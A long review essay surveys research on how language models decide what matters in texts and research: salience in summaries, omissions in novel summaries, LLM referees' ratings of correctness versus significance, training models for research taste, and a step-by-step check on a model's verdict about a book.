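Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model given fewer words drops the least important information first. They chose texts that the models were unlikely to have learned ready-made summaries of: 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 "related work" sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts.

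To track content across summaries of different lengths, the researchers turned it into questions. GPT-4o read a sample of summaries and proposed questions that most documents of that kind would answer, such as which condition a trial treated. The researchers then merged duplicates, leaving 10 to 21 questions for each kind of text. Another model answered every question from the full document and split each answer into separate claims, and a checking program counted how many of those claims each summary contained. If the full answer makes eight claims and the 20-word summary contains two, the question scores 0.25 at that length. A question that still scores well at ten words counts as highly salient.

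The summaries of trials showed a clear order of priority. Even ten-word summaries included a trial's focus and the condition it treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts kept that information fairly consistently, so the models were not simply keeping whatever trial abstracts usually mention.

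The models were also highly consistent. When they summarised everything five times, the scores for the questions correlated at about 0.98 between runs. But summaries filled at random scored 0.92, because averages over a hundred or more documents hardly change, however the summariser chooses what to include. Decisions about individual claims are better evidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model's decisions to keep or drop a claim agreed between runs at about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other texts. So if a model leaves the household salt purchases out of one summary, it will probably leave them out of the next.

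Different models also tend to keep the same things. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on news stories and chat conversations, counting how many of ten summaries of different lengths contained each word. Names and central events had the highest counts, and the seven language models tested resembled one another much more than they resembled older summarising programs. Models from the same developer tended to be most alike, whereas Trienes and colleagues had found no consistent similarity within model families. In either case, asking a second model what matters in a text gives a less independent opinion than asking a second person might.

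### What models rate as important

The same models were much less consistent when Trienes and colleagues asked them directly to rate how important each question was from 1 to 5. The correlation between runs was 0.76 for GPT-4o but only 0.20 for OLMo, a small open model. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with what the models kept in their 200-word summaries, from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. For example, models rated the limitations of an astrophysics study 3.6 out of 5, but their summaries contained so little about them that the equivalent score was 1.1.

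The scoring method may exaggerate this gap. A summary that gives the gist of a long answer scores low because it contains few of the answer's claims, even if the gist was what made the question important. People's ratings may not match their summaries either. A reviewer who thinks the new letters are the best thing in a biography may still spend most of the review on the subject's life, because readers need to know who the person was. The researchers did not ask their experts to write summaries, so it is not known whether people's summaries would have matched their own ratings any better.

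Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to read the internal activity of some of the open models and predict how important each word would turn out to be in the summaries. It did well on the middle and later layers of the network. This suggests that information about what a model will select is present inside it, but not that the model uses this information when someone asks for a rating.

The same model may therefore name the tables of household purchases when asked for the salt-tax monograph's most important contribution, but write about royal finance when asked for a 50-word summary. GPT-4o's stated ratings were closer to the experts' than its summaries were, contrary to the principle that actions reveal preferences better than words.

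### Experts who disagree

Eighteen experts rated the same questions on the same scale. Three physicians rated the trial questions, and five people rated each of the other sets. The table gives their average agreement with one another, with GPT-4o's ratings, and with the content that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, kept in its summaries. GPT-4o had the highest average agreement for ratings (0.53) and Llama the highest for summaries (0.35).

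| Kind of text | Experts with one another | GPT-4o's ratings with experts | Llama's summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The first two columns are directly comparable, since both average the correlations between pairs of raters who used the same scale on the same questions. For every kind of text, GPT-4o agreed with a typical expert more closely than the experts agreed with one another. For ratings, the low agreement among experts undermines Trienes and colleagues' conclusion that what models treat as important matches human perceptions only weakly.

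A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if its ratings lie near the middle of theirs. Suppose each expert's rating combines a shared view with independent personal leanings. Ratings that matched the shared view exactly would then correlate with each expert's ratings at about the square root of the correlation between experts. For trials this limit is √0.46, or about 0.68, and GPT-4o reached 0.56. For astrophysics the limit is 0.40, and GPT-4o's 0.44 exceeds it, which shows how rough these figures are with five raters and 13 questions.

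The conclusion about summaries is harder to dismiss. In the clinical trials, where the physicians agreed moderately well with one another, the six models with detailed results correlated with them at only 0.24 to 0.34, and summaries filled at random correlated at 0.31. Either the models choose no better than chance by the physicians' standards, or this measure can barely detect good choices. The results for two of the questions suggest at least some real difference between the models and the physicians. All three physicians gave the statistical results 5 out of 5, while the models' summaries had an equivalent score of 2.5. For the study's implications and recommendations, the summaries scored 4.6, while the physicians averaged 2.0, and one of them wrote that drawing the implications was the reader's job.

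These experts rated kinds of information, with one sample answer to look at. Nearly all the astrophysicists thought a study's main findings belong in a summary, but the researchers did not ask them which finding in a particular paper was the main one. To answer the question about Darwin, a model has to choose among the book's main ideas.

### What people mark and what they write

When many people highlight passages of the same web page for their own later use, researchers can check whether a model would have kept the same sentences. If readers marked 20 sentences and a model's shortened version keeps 12 of them, it scores 0.6. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) warns that the raw score means little, because a sentence's position and length also affect it. After correction for both, a language model still did better than chance, but a simple word-based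 method from 1958 achieved about half of that effect. The paper claims only that highlights record what readers chose to keep. They don't record how readers rated a sentence, and a student may highlight one because she didn't understand it.

*Selection, Not Salience* (2026) also studied highlights, and found that models asked to extract passages without examples to learn from were poor at predicting what people marked. It reports that readers mostly mark the same things, with only small differences due to personal preference. They agreed more than the astrophysicists did, perhaps because it is easier to agree on which sentences of a page are worth keeping than on whether context matters more than limitations in astrophysics generally.

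*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts included very long documents, science articles rewritten for the public, and European Union laws. Raters who did not know which summary was which ranked the human one above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

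Several earlier studies found that people liked models' summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues think those studies asked for a single overall preference, which let fluent prose make up for missing content. They also had people write new summaries that no model could have seen in training, and the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew. The human writers compressed the source more and departed further from its order, reorganising the material by argument or narrative. A summary that follows the author's order may also reproduce the author's judgement of what matters, which could reasonably worry a reader who wants an independent opinion of a monograph. Informativeness is only part of picking out what matters, because a summary can be full of accurate information and still give the central claim no more room than anything else.

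### Whole novels

Picking out what matters is much harder in a book than in an abstract. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided famous books because a model might have learned other people's summaries of them. They hired 14 people who had already read novels from 2023 or 2024 for pleasure, and had them assess 130 summaries that five models of the time had written of 26 novels. The readers checked 3,158 separate claims and commented freely on each summary.

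In summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best model, 91% of the claims were faithful to the book. But readers said that 52% of its summaries omitted something important, compared with 65% to 85% for the other models. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries left out key events, and readers found that 19% to 46% gave something too much emphasis. At least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus overemphasised the ending at the expense of the beginning. Several of the other models confused characters in the story with names from the dedication or the author's biography, which were in the same file.

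The average summary was about a two-hundredth of the length of the novel, so it had to omit a great deal. Kim and colleagues did not have people write summaries for comparison, and only one reader commented on each book. We can't tell how many omissions the same readers would have found in a human summary, or whether a second reader would have complained about the same omissions. But the study does show that a summary can be accurate and still leave out important things, so a user who confirms every statement in it still doesn't know whether it omits the most important thing in the book.

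In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 older novels with the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia. They matched each sentence of every summary to the chapters it described. The number of sentences about a chapter roughly shows how much weight the summariser gave it. The strongest models covered the novels about as fully as people did. Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average, compared with 17% for GPT-5.4 and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the smallest models skipped more than 40%.

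The models' summaries still favoured endings more than Wikipedia's did. On a scale from 0 (the start of a novel) to 1 (the end), the average sentence in a Wikipedia summary described a point at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but GPT-5.4 had a noticeable spike in sentences about the last part of the book. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since the ending of a detective story deserves extra space. And because there was only one Wikipedia summary per novel, nobody knows how much two human summaries would have differed.

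The models distributed their attention more as people did when Hicke and colleagues gave them only the title and author than when they had the full text. The average position was 0.53 from memory and 0.57 or slightly below with the full text. A model working from memory may be drawing on what generations of readers have written about the novel, but its summaries were also less detailed and more likely to include events that aren't in the novel.

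*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. Language models scored the results. The summaries from the full text usually scored higher, but those from memory often did for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The scoring models may have just recognised a familiar account of these books. Even so, a good answer about a famous book is poor evidence that a model can select what matters in a new one.

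The model has nothing to remember about the salt-tax monograph, and a preference for endings could do more harm here than with a novel. Scholars often use the last chapter to explain what their book has contributed. If the model gives that chapter extra weight, it is more likely to repeat the author's assessment and overlook tables in the middle that she thought were routine.

Models have the same difficulty with unpublished work. In *Reading Subtext*, by Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), writers judged models' summaries of short stories they had written, which had never appeared online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B all made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries and struggled to interpret difficult subtext. Language models' ratings of the summaries did not correlate well with the writers' ratings. The models tested are several generations old, and a writer is not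 a neutral judge of what matters in her story. But she knows what she left unsaid, so she can tell when a summary misses something that the events alone don't supply.

### From plot to contribution

None of these studies compares a model's choice of a book's most important contribution with the choices of qualified readers. In the nearest test for whole books, by Hicke and colleagues, strong models spread their summaries over a novel much as Wikipedia's editors did. But the amount of space an idea takes up is a poor guide to its importance. Darwin set out natural selection mainly in one chapter of the *Origin*, and a summary that covered every chapter in proportion to its length would give far more space to pigeons, fossils and islands.

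*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) is closer in subject. It uses a language model to estimate how much different parts of a research article contribute, because asking experts each time would be slow and expensive. But it explicitly does not ask the model to decide how good, new or significant the article is, or treat the model's estimates as a substitute for expert judgement. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) concerns finding evidence in literary works for claims that scholars have already decided are worth supporting.

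People who have used models to interpret literature report a more specific weakness. *Story Ribbons* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that uses a language model to chart a story's characters and themes. Eight participants said the model failed to bring out deeper literary insights. One asked it for the lessons of *Alice in Wonderland* and found its answers, such as the absurdity of authority, superficial. Five were uneasy about its more subjective ratings, such as importance, which one of them called "a large part of the critic's job". These are impressions, and most participants were not much bothered by the model's errors. A superficial answer can also be correct. Many critics would agree that *Alice* mocks authority, and the participant presumably wanted something she hadn't already thought of.

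Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who had read a new scholarly book, as Kim and colleagues did for novels, and asking each one separately to name its most important contribution by a stated standard. They could then compare how often two readers named the same contribution with how often a model and a reader did. Counting matches on the top choice would avoid the weakness of rank correlation, but someone would have to decide whether differently worded answers named the same contribution. Kim and colleagues paid $200 for the assessment of each book. At that rate, five readers for each of 26 books would cost $26,000, and it might be harder to find five people who had already read the same specialized new book than to raise the money.

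## How well AI systems judge which work is important

A model that can find the main claim in each of forty papers on salt taxes may still be unable to pick the five a historian should read. Picking them requires comparing whole works and judging which matter more. Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from research evaluation, because editors, conference committees and scientists record their judgements of other people's work, and researchers can compare a model's judgements with theirs.

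### A language model as referee

A journal's referee has to judge whether a paper is right and whether it is worth publishing. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) tested which of these judgements a language model can make. They gave GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, the full conference versions of papers from the American Finance Association's 2024 annual meeting and from six National Bureau of Economic Research finance meetings that year.

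Lu and colleagues used a three-sentence prompt to ask GPT-4o to act as a referee for a finance journal. The model scored each paper from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and clarity of exposition, and from 0 to 100 overall. Significance meant how important the question was and how large the contribution would be if the results were correct. Lu and colleagues ran the prompt four times on each paper and averaged the scores. They then checked which papers had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years of the meeting.

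Of the 276 papers in the main analysis, 18 (6.5%) had appeared in one of those journals. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to be among them, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. This estimate controls for the authors' university, publication record and editorial posts. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have memorized the outcomes. When the researchers asked it whether each paper had been published, it replied for at least 90% of them that it didn't know.

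To find out which judgements carried the information, they tested the four scores one at a time in a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α·s + β·x + μ

Here p is the chance of publication and s is the model's score, measured in standard deviations. The term x stands for the paper's length, the number of authors and their standing, and μ stands for the organisation that held the meeting. Raising the score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of publication by e^α, so if α is zero, the odds don't vary with the score. The z-value is α divided by its standard error, and statisticians usually rule out an α of zero only if z is beyond about ±2. The brackets after the odds give approximate 95% ranges, calculated from α and z.

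| Score | GPT-4o: α (z) | GPT-4o: odds multiplied by | GPT-5: α (z) | GPT-5: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.691 (2.00) | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.9) | 0.677 (2.31) | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.5) |
| Exposition | 0.667 (2.68) | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.2) | 0.490 (1.71) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |
| Originality | −0.069 (−0.33) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.4) | −0.148 (−0.66) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.3) |
| Significance | −0.141 (−0.56) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.4) | 0.389 (1.33) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.6) |

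Papers that GPT-4o rated as more correct or clearer had about twice the odds of publication. Its scores for originality and significance did not help predict publication. Its overall score predicted publication less well than either the correctness or the clarity score alone, presumably because it also reflected judgements of originality and significance.

GPT-4o might have done badly on significance because nobody had told it how much importance counts, so the researchers gave it a guide for referees by Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, who say that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. GPT-4o's scores for originality and significance still did not predict publication. Its correctness score still did (0.758, z = 2.16), but its overall score no longer did (0.203, z = 0.80).

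GPT-5 was stricter but showed much the same split, as did GPT-4o on 41 accounting papers, five of which appeared in a leading journal in the field. Lu and colleagues conclude that language models "can check whether research is right, but not whether it matters", and would leave judgements of contribution to people.

### How much 18 publications can show

The data don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. For GPT-4o, the range for significance runs from halving the odds of publication to raising them by about 40%. An effect as large as the one estimated for correctness is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one that an editor would still find useful is possible. For GPT-5, the range extends to multiplying the odds by 2.6, so its significance scores could be as informative as its correctness scores. Only the correctness estimate passes the usual statistical threshold, but the gap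 between it (0.677) and the significance estimate (0.389) is well within the margin of error.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Each regression estimated about seven quantities from 18 published papers, whereas a common rule of thumb is to have around ten successes (here, publications) per quantity. The coefficient for exposition does look unstable, since it fell from 0.667 to 0.007 after GPT-4o had read the referee guide, though the papers were as clear as before. In the accounting sample, the coefficient for originality was 0.904 (z = 1.62), which is larger than anything in the table, but that sample had only five publications, too few to tell whether the result is luck.

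Committees had already selected all the papers. If they had rejected the unimportant ones, the remaining papers would have varied little in importance, leaving little difference for the model to detect. Committees also screen for correctness, so this explains the split only if they were stricter about importance.

Publication is also a noisy measure of importance. Lu and colleagues cite Welch, who showed that referees often disagree widely about the same paper, and Gans and Shepherd, who wrote about classic papers that journals had once rejected. Even a perfect judge of importance would fail to predict decisions like those. Finance journals keep their referees' reports confidential, so nobody could check whether human scores for significance would have predicted publication in this sample better than GPT-4o's did.

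The positive finding is also odd, because if most submissions are correct and importance decides which are published, correctness should not predict publication so well. The correctness and exposition scores may have partly measured how close a paper was to being finished. Authors who have already revised a paper for a journal's referees will have fixed many errors and unclear passages, and such a paper is more likely to appear within two years. At least one paper in the sample was online at its journal by 28 October 2023, before any of the meetings. The finance study gives good reason to distrust GPT-4o's scores for significance, but it doesn't show that models in general can't judge importance.

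### Large differences and small ones

Models do better when the works they compare differ more in importance. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used H1 Connect, a service where biomedical researchers recommend articles to their colleagues. They asked models to use titles and abstracts to distinguish 4,994 articles that at least three experts had recommended from 4,538 unrecommended articles in the same journal issues. GPT-5 was right 68.5% of the time with no examples and up to 71.9% with six. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Most of the models labelled many unrecommended articles as recommended.

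The models did much worse at grading articles that an expert had already recommended. The expert had rated each article good, very good or exceptional, and the researchers used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-5's best accuracy was 40.7%. Only one expert had rated each article, and another might often have chosen a different grade, so we don't know how much better a model could have done. A missing recommendation is also hard to interpret, since it may only mean that no expert on the service had read the article.

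Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* They studied submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference that presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a small number for talks, called orals. They took 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers on matching topics, removed any sign of the decision, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review each one.

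All three models rated the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones. The median rating from GPT-5.4 and Claude was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, while Gemini was more lenient, with medians of 8 and 6. But none of the models rated papers accepted for oral presentation reliably higher than those accepted as posters. The human reviewers did, with median ratings of 4.0 for rejected papers, 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

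The comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference used their ratings to help decide which papers became orals, so the ratings naturally agree with the decisions. Each paper's human rating is also an average over several reviewers, whereas each model reviewed the paper once. The models may have missed what made the orals stand out, or three reviews by the same model might have shown a difference that a single review could not.

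The models were also more likely than the human reviewers to say that a paper lacked comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviewers more often objected to how much computing a method needed. A missing comparison is easy to notice in almost any paper, but to see that a method needs too much computing to be worth using, a reviewer needs some idea of who would use it and how much computing power they have.

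### Scores in the upper middle

Scientists are especially qualified to judge ideas that build on their own work. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that AI systems had generated from the research problems in the scientists' own recent papers. They gave 25,139 sets of ratings, each covering a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and the scientist's willingness to adopt it. The researchers then gave the same instructions to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the literature.

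The correlation between an AI judge's ratings and the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35 for any of the qualities. A correlation of 0.35 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The judges agreed most with the scientists on how likely a hypothesis was to be true.

They also rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale, a pattern psychologists call central tendency. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. GPT-4o's overall scores for the finance papers were clustered even more tightly, with a mean of 81.9 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 2.4. At ICLR, human reviewers used the whole scale, but none of the three models gave the top or bottom rating.

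The narrow range of scores may have a simple statistical cause. A judge who can't tell two ideas apart, and wants to avoid large errors, does best to give both a typical score. Training on raters' choices may add to the effect, since raters seldom object to mild praise. A narrow range does no harm if the order within it is right, because a researcher can stretch the scores afterwards, as Lu and colleagues did. But stretching can't separate works that get the same score, so a historian whose model gives 31 of her 40 papers a 7 learns very little about which to read.

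The scientists' ratings are not a neutral measure of quality. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. A model that ignored this preference would be fairer but would agree with the scientists less. The scientists were also judging untested proposals of one or two sentences, and the three AI judges date from 2025.

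A newer model has done better in a much smaller comparison. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system to find plausible research ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. Another AI system tried out some of the ideas and wrote reports on the results, and GPT-5.5 judged which reports were better. To check GPT-5.5's judgements, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Five people compared each of ten pairs of reports.

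In eight of the ten pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the report that most of the five experts preferred. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. As with ratings of what matters within a text, a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it stays close to their shared view. Suppose that in every pair one report is somewhat better, and that each expert has a chance p of preferring it. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 when p is 0.7. A judge who always picked the better report would agree with individual experts 70% of the time. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to that limit, so it may have judged these reports about as well as any judge could show by this measure.

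But there were only ten pairs, and someone tossing a coin would match the majority on eight or more of them about once in 18 tries. The 95% range for the judge's agreement with individuals is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Also, the experts were comparing the overall quality of reports by an AI system, and importance is only one part of that. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas, and much of the evidence for their method depends on the judge being sound. Still, the result counts against any general claim that models can't judge research as well as a typical expert.

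### Training for taste

Most of the models in these comparisons had no special training for the task, and such training makes a large difference. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on examples from H1 Connect, its accuracy at recognising recommended articles rose from 64.6% to 84.0%, well above GPT-5's. A much smaller and older kind of program that had learned from biomedical text reached 80.8%. However, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at distinguishing the three grades of recommendation rose only from 36.3% to 46.3% with training.

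The most ambitious attempt is by Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations over time. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had far more citations. They then trained models to read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reason about them, and pick the paper with more citations, rewarding only correct picks.

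The test showed a model each pair of papers in both orders, and the model had to pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would succeed in a quarter of cases. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 got 81.6% without any special training.

This result counts against a blanket claim that models can't judge which work matters, at least if citations are a sign of importance. The trained model was also 83.1% accurate on papers from 2025, after the training period. Training on citations raised the model's accuracy at picking the paper that ICLR's reviewers had rated higher from 76.8% to 88.5%. A model trained only on computer science improved on physics and mathematics too. So the training seems to have taught the model something about what researchers in general reward.

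Some of that may be superficial, because a paper on a fashionable topic gets more citations than an equally good one on an unfashionable topic, and a model can learn which topics are fashionable. Tong and colleagues checked for this by comparing papers on similar topics, and papers linked to the same academic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They accept that these checks can't remove every bias. Their model is also given only the title and abstract, where authors say how important their own work is.

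Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume, who thought that the joint verdict of qualified critics sets the standard of taste, and that such critics are rare. A citation count is a different sort of verdict, because anyone who publishes can cite, whether or not they are a good judge, and researchers often cite a paper because a referee expects to see it.

Bao and colleagues came closer to Hume's idea by training models on the scientists' own ratings. Given two ideas that one scientist had rated, their biology model picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, and their social-science model did so 64% of the time. An o4-mini judge without this training did so 43% of the time, partly because it gave many ideas nearly the same score. The researchers' baseline for human agreement is 61%, which is how often two conference reviewers preferred the same paper. But those reviewers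 were judging other people's papers, so the figures don't show that the trained models judge ideas better than scientists do.

Studies of literary taste also find that training helps. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences between Reddit stories 73% of the time, and models trained on such preferences agreed 78% of the time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a much lower average of 53.9% for untrained judges on subjective writing preferences. The best trained model reached 81.8% in English, but trained models averaged only 58.2%. The judges' accuracy also varied widely by genre, so a model that judges one kind of story well may not judge another well.

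*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models through the ordinary training that makes a model helpful, and tested them at each stage as writers and judges of short stories. The training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable stories by others. It also made their judgements depend more on a story's length and on which story came first. Whether larger models change in the same way is an open question.

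Researchers also use taste to decide what to do next. Tong and colleagues used their trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas, and three large language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version about four times out of five. But nobody carried out the ideas, so this mostly shows that the judges agreed with one another. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at stating the same ideas.

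A low match between the models' proposals and human papers could mean that the models had found good ideas people had missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those that matched no human paper were rated lowest. The models were fairly good at identifying the directions a field was taking, but less good at turning them into a specific approach worth trying.

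### No agreed answer about importance

A referee can judge whether an analysis supports its conclusion mainly from the data and argument in the paper, but importance depends partly on what other people do afterwards. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists took almost no notice of them until 1900. A model that accurately predicted in 1870 how often biologists would cite each paper over the next twenty years would have ranked Mendel's near the bottom.

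We can say that Mendel's paper was always important and biologists overlooked it, or that it became important when they began to use it. In the first sense, "important" means something like deserving attention, and no later event proves a judge right. In the second, a judge is making a prediction that researchers can eventually check. Almost every test of AI judges uses the second sense because it provides an answer to score against, but people who ask which paper matters often mean the first.

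The choice of which answers count as correct can determine how well a model appears to do. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, tested ten models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 papers from six fields. For what they call a paper's innovativeness, the models' ratings had almost no correlation with the correct answers for the novelty of its concepts, its distance in meaning from earlier work, or how far it broke with the existing literature. These results seem to strongly support Lu and colleagues, and they come from more recent models.

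But the correct answers came from a formula. Citations make up 29.5% of a paper's total score, the prestige of the journal 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries involved 10.1%. The formula calculates novelty from measures such as the number of topics a paper covers and how different its text is from other texts. Mendel's paper would have scored badly in 1890 because it had one author and hardly any citations, and it appeared in a provincial journal. If a model's judgement of novelty differs from the formula's, either could be wrong. Gao and colleagues plan to add verdicts from human experts.

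Their formula also affects what counts as an improvement. Models usually did better when they could look up a paper's citations, authors and journal, which is unsurprising because those facts make up more than half of the answer. A model that looks up a paper's citation count is reporting other people's interest in the paper, and a paper published last week has no citations yet.

Citations are a crude measure even of influence. *From Citations to Contributions* points out that a standard count gives a paper the same credit whether it supplied the central idea of a later work or was mentioned in passing in the introduction. It proposes giving each paper one unit of credit and dividing it between the paper's own content and the works it cites, according to how much each contributed. Cited works then pass some of their share back to the works they relied on. We would learn more about which papers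 later research depended on, but not whether that research was worth doing.

Experts' judgements and citations don't agree closely enough for either to substitute for the other. When Wu and colleagues compared the three grades of recommendation with citation figures, GPT-5's grades followed citations more closely than the experts' own grades did, but they matched the experts' grades only two times in five.

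*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) has models choose between the next step recommended in a paper and a plausible alternative from a related paper. It uses their choices to describe each model's taste rather than grade it, which seems sensible while people disagree about which choice is right. The historian could learn from such a description that a model prefers new data to new theory, for example, and decide whether she shares that preference before letting the model sort her forty papers.

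Wide use of such models could also cause the drift towards their predictions that Prewitt feared. If many historians of taxation asked the same model which five papers to read, those papers would get more citations than the other thirty-five, even if they were poor choices.

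## How to obtain a verdict on a book and check it

A user can learn a good deal about whether a model's verdict on a particular book is sound by asking for it in a way that exposes the common faults. Average results from hundreds of papers don't show whether a single verdict is sound. The procedure in the table needs only a chat model and, for the last step, two people who have read the book.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
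|---|---|
| 1. State the standard and the audience | The model's reasons appeal to some other standard |
| 2. Supply the full text | The model gives the same answer, for the same reasons, without the text |
| 3. Have the model list the candidates before ranking any | Someone who knows the book can name a serious candidate that is missing |
| 4. Compare the candidates in pairs, in both orders | The winner depends on which candidate comes first |
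| 5. Repeat in new conversations | The winner varies from one run to the next |
| 6. Change the standard | The winner stays the same when it ought to change |
| 7. Hide the author's name | The verdict changes when the name returns |
| 8. Object without giving a reason | The model switches to another candidate |
| 9. Ask for the passage that supports the verdict, and read it | The passage doesn't exist, or doesn't support the verdict |
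| 10. Compare with at least two human readers | The readers agree with each other but not with the model |

### Setting up the question

If a user asks only for the book's most important contribution, the model has to supply the standard, and it may supply a different one next time. She could instead ask which idea in the *Origin* best explained something nobody had explained before, and say that the answer is for students starting a biology degree. If her standard has several parts, she should ask about them one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists its criteria can affect a model's scores. Even a clear standard doesn't guarantee a good judgement. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide for referees, its scores for significance became no more informative.

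Without the full text, a model has only the title, the publisher's description and whatever it remembers. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to rate recent economics papers and varied how much of each paper's text it saw. It rated papers from leading and minor journals about the same when it saw 1% of the text or less, but rated papers from the more prestigious journals higher when it saw half or more. The *Origin* will often fail the test of asking for a verdict without the text, because the model has learned so much about the book from other writers.

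The model should list the candidates before it ranks them because what it has already written affects what it writes next. If it starts by naming natural selection, it is likely to defend that choice and may never consider common descent. The user should then edit the list. She can add what the model missed and merge entries that overlap, since if pigeons, fossils and islands each have an entry, the evidence can't be ranked as a whole against the other candidates. She should also make the descriptions about equally long and have one writer, human or machine, word them all.

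### Longer descriptions and model-written prose

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that language models acting as judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that ratings rose with a paper's length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. Their papers averaged about 12,300 words, so most were in the range where longer papers tended to get higher ratings. But the researchers didn't vary length experimentally, and the longer papers may have contained more research.

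Models may also favour prose like their own. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference using 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and 100 that DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. One of those models also refereed the papers. The model-written papers averaged 6.21 out of 10 and the human ones 5.94. Because the simulation accepted any paper scoring 6 or more, this small gap led it to accept 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, they preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's 33.3%.

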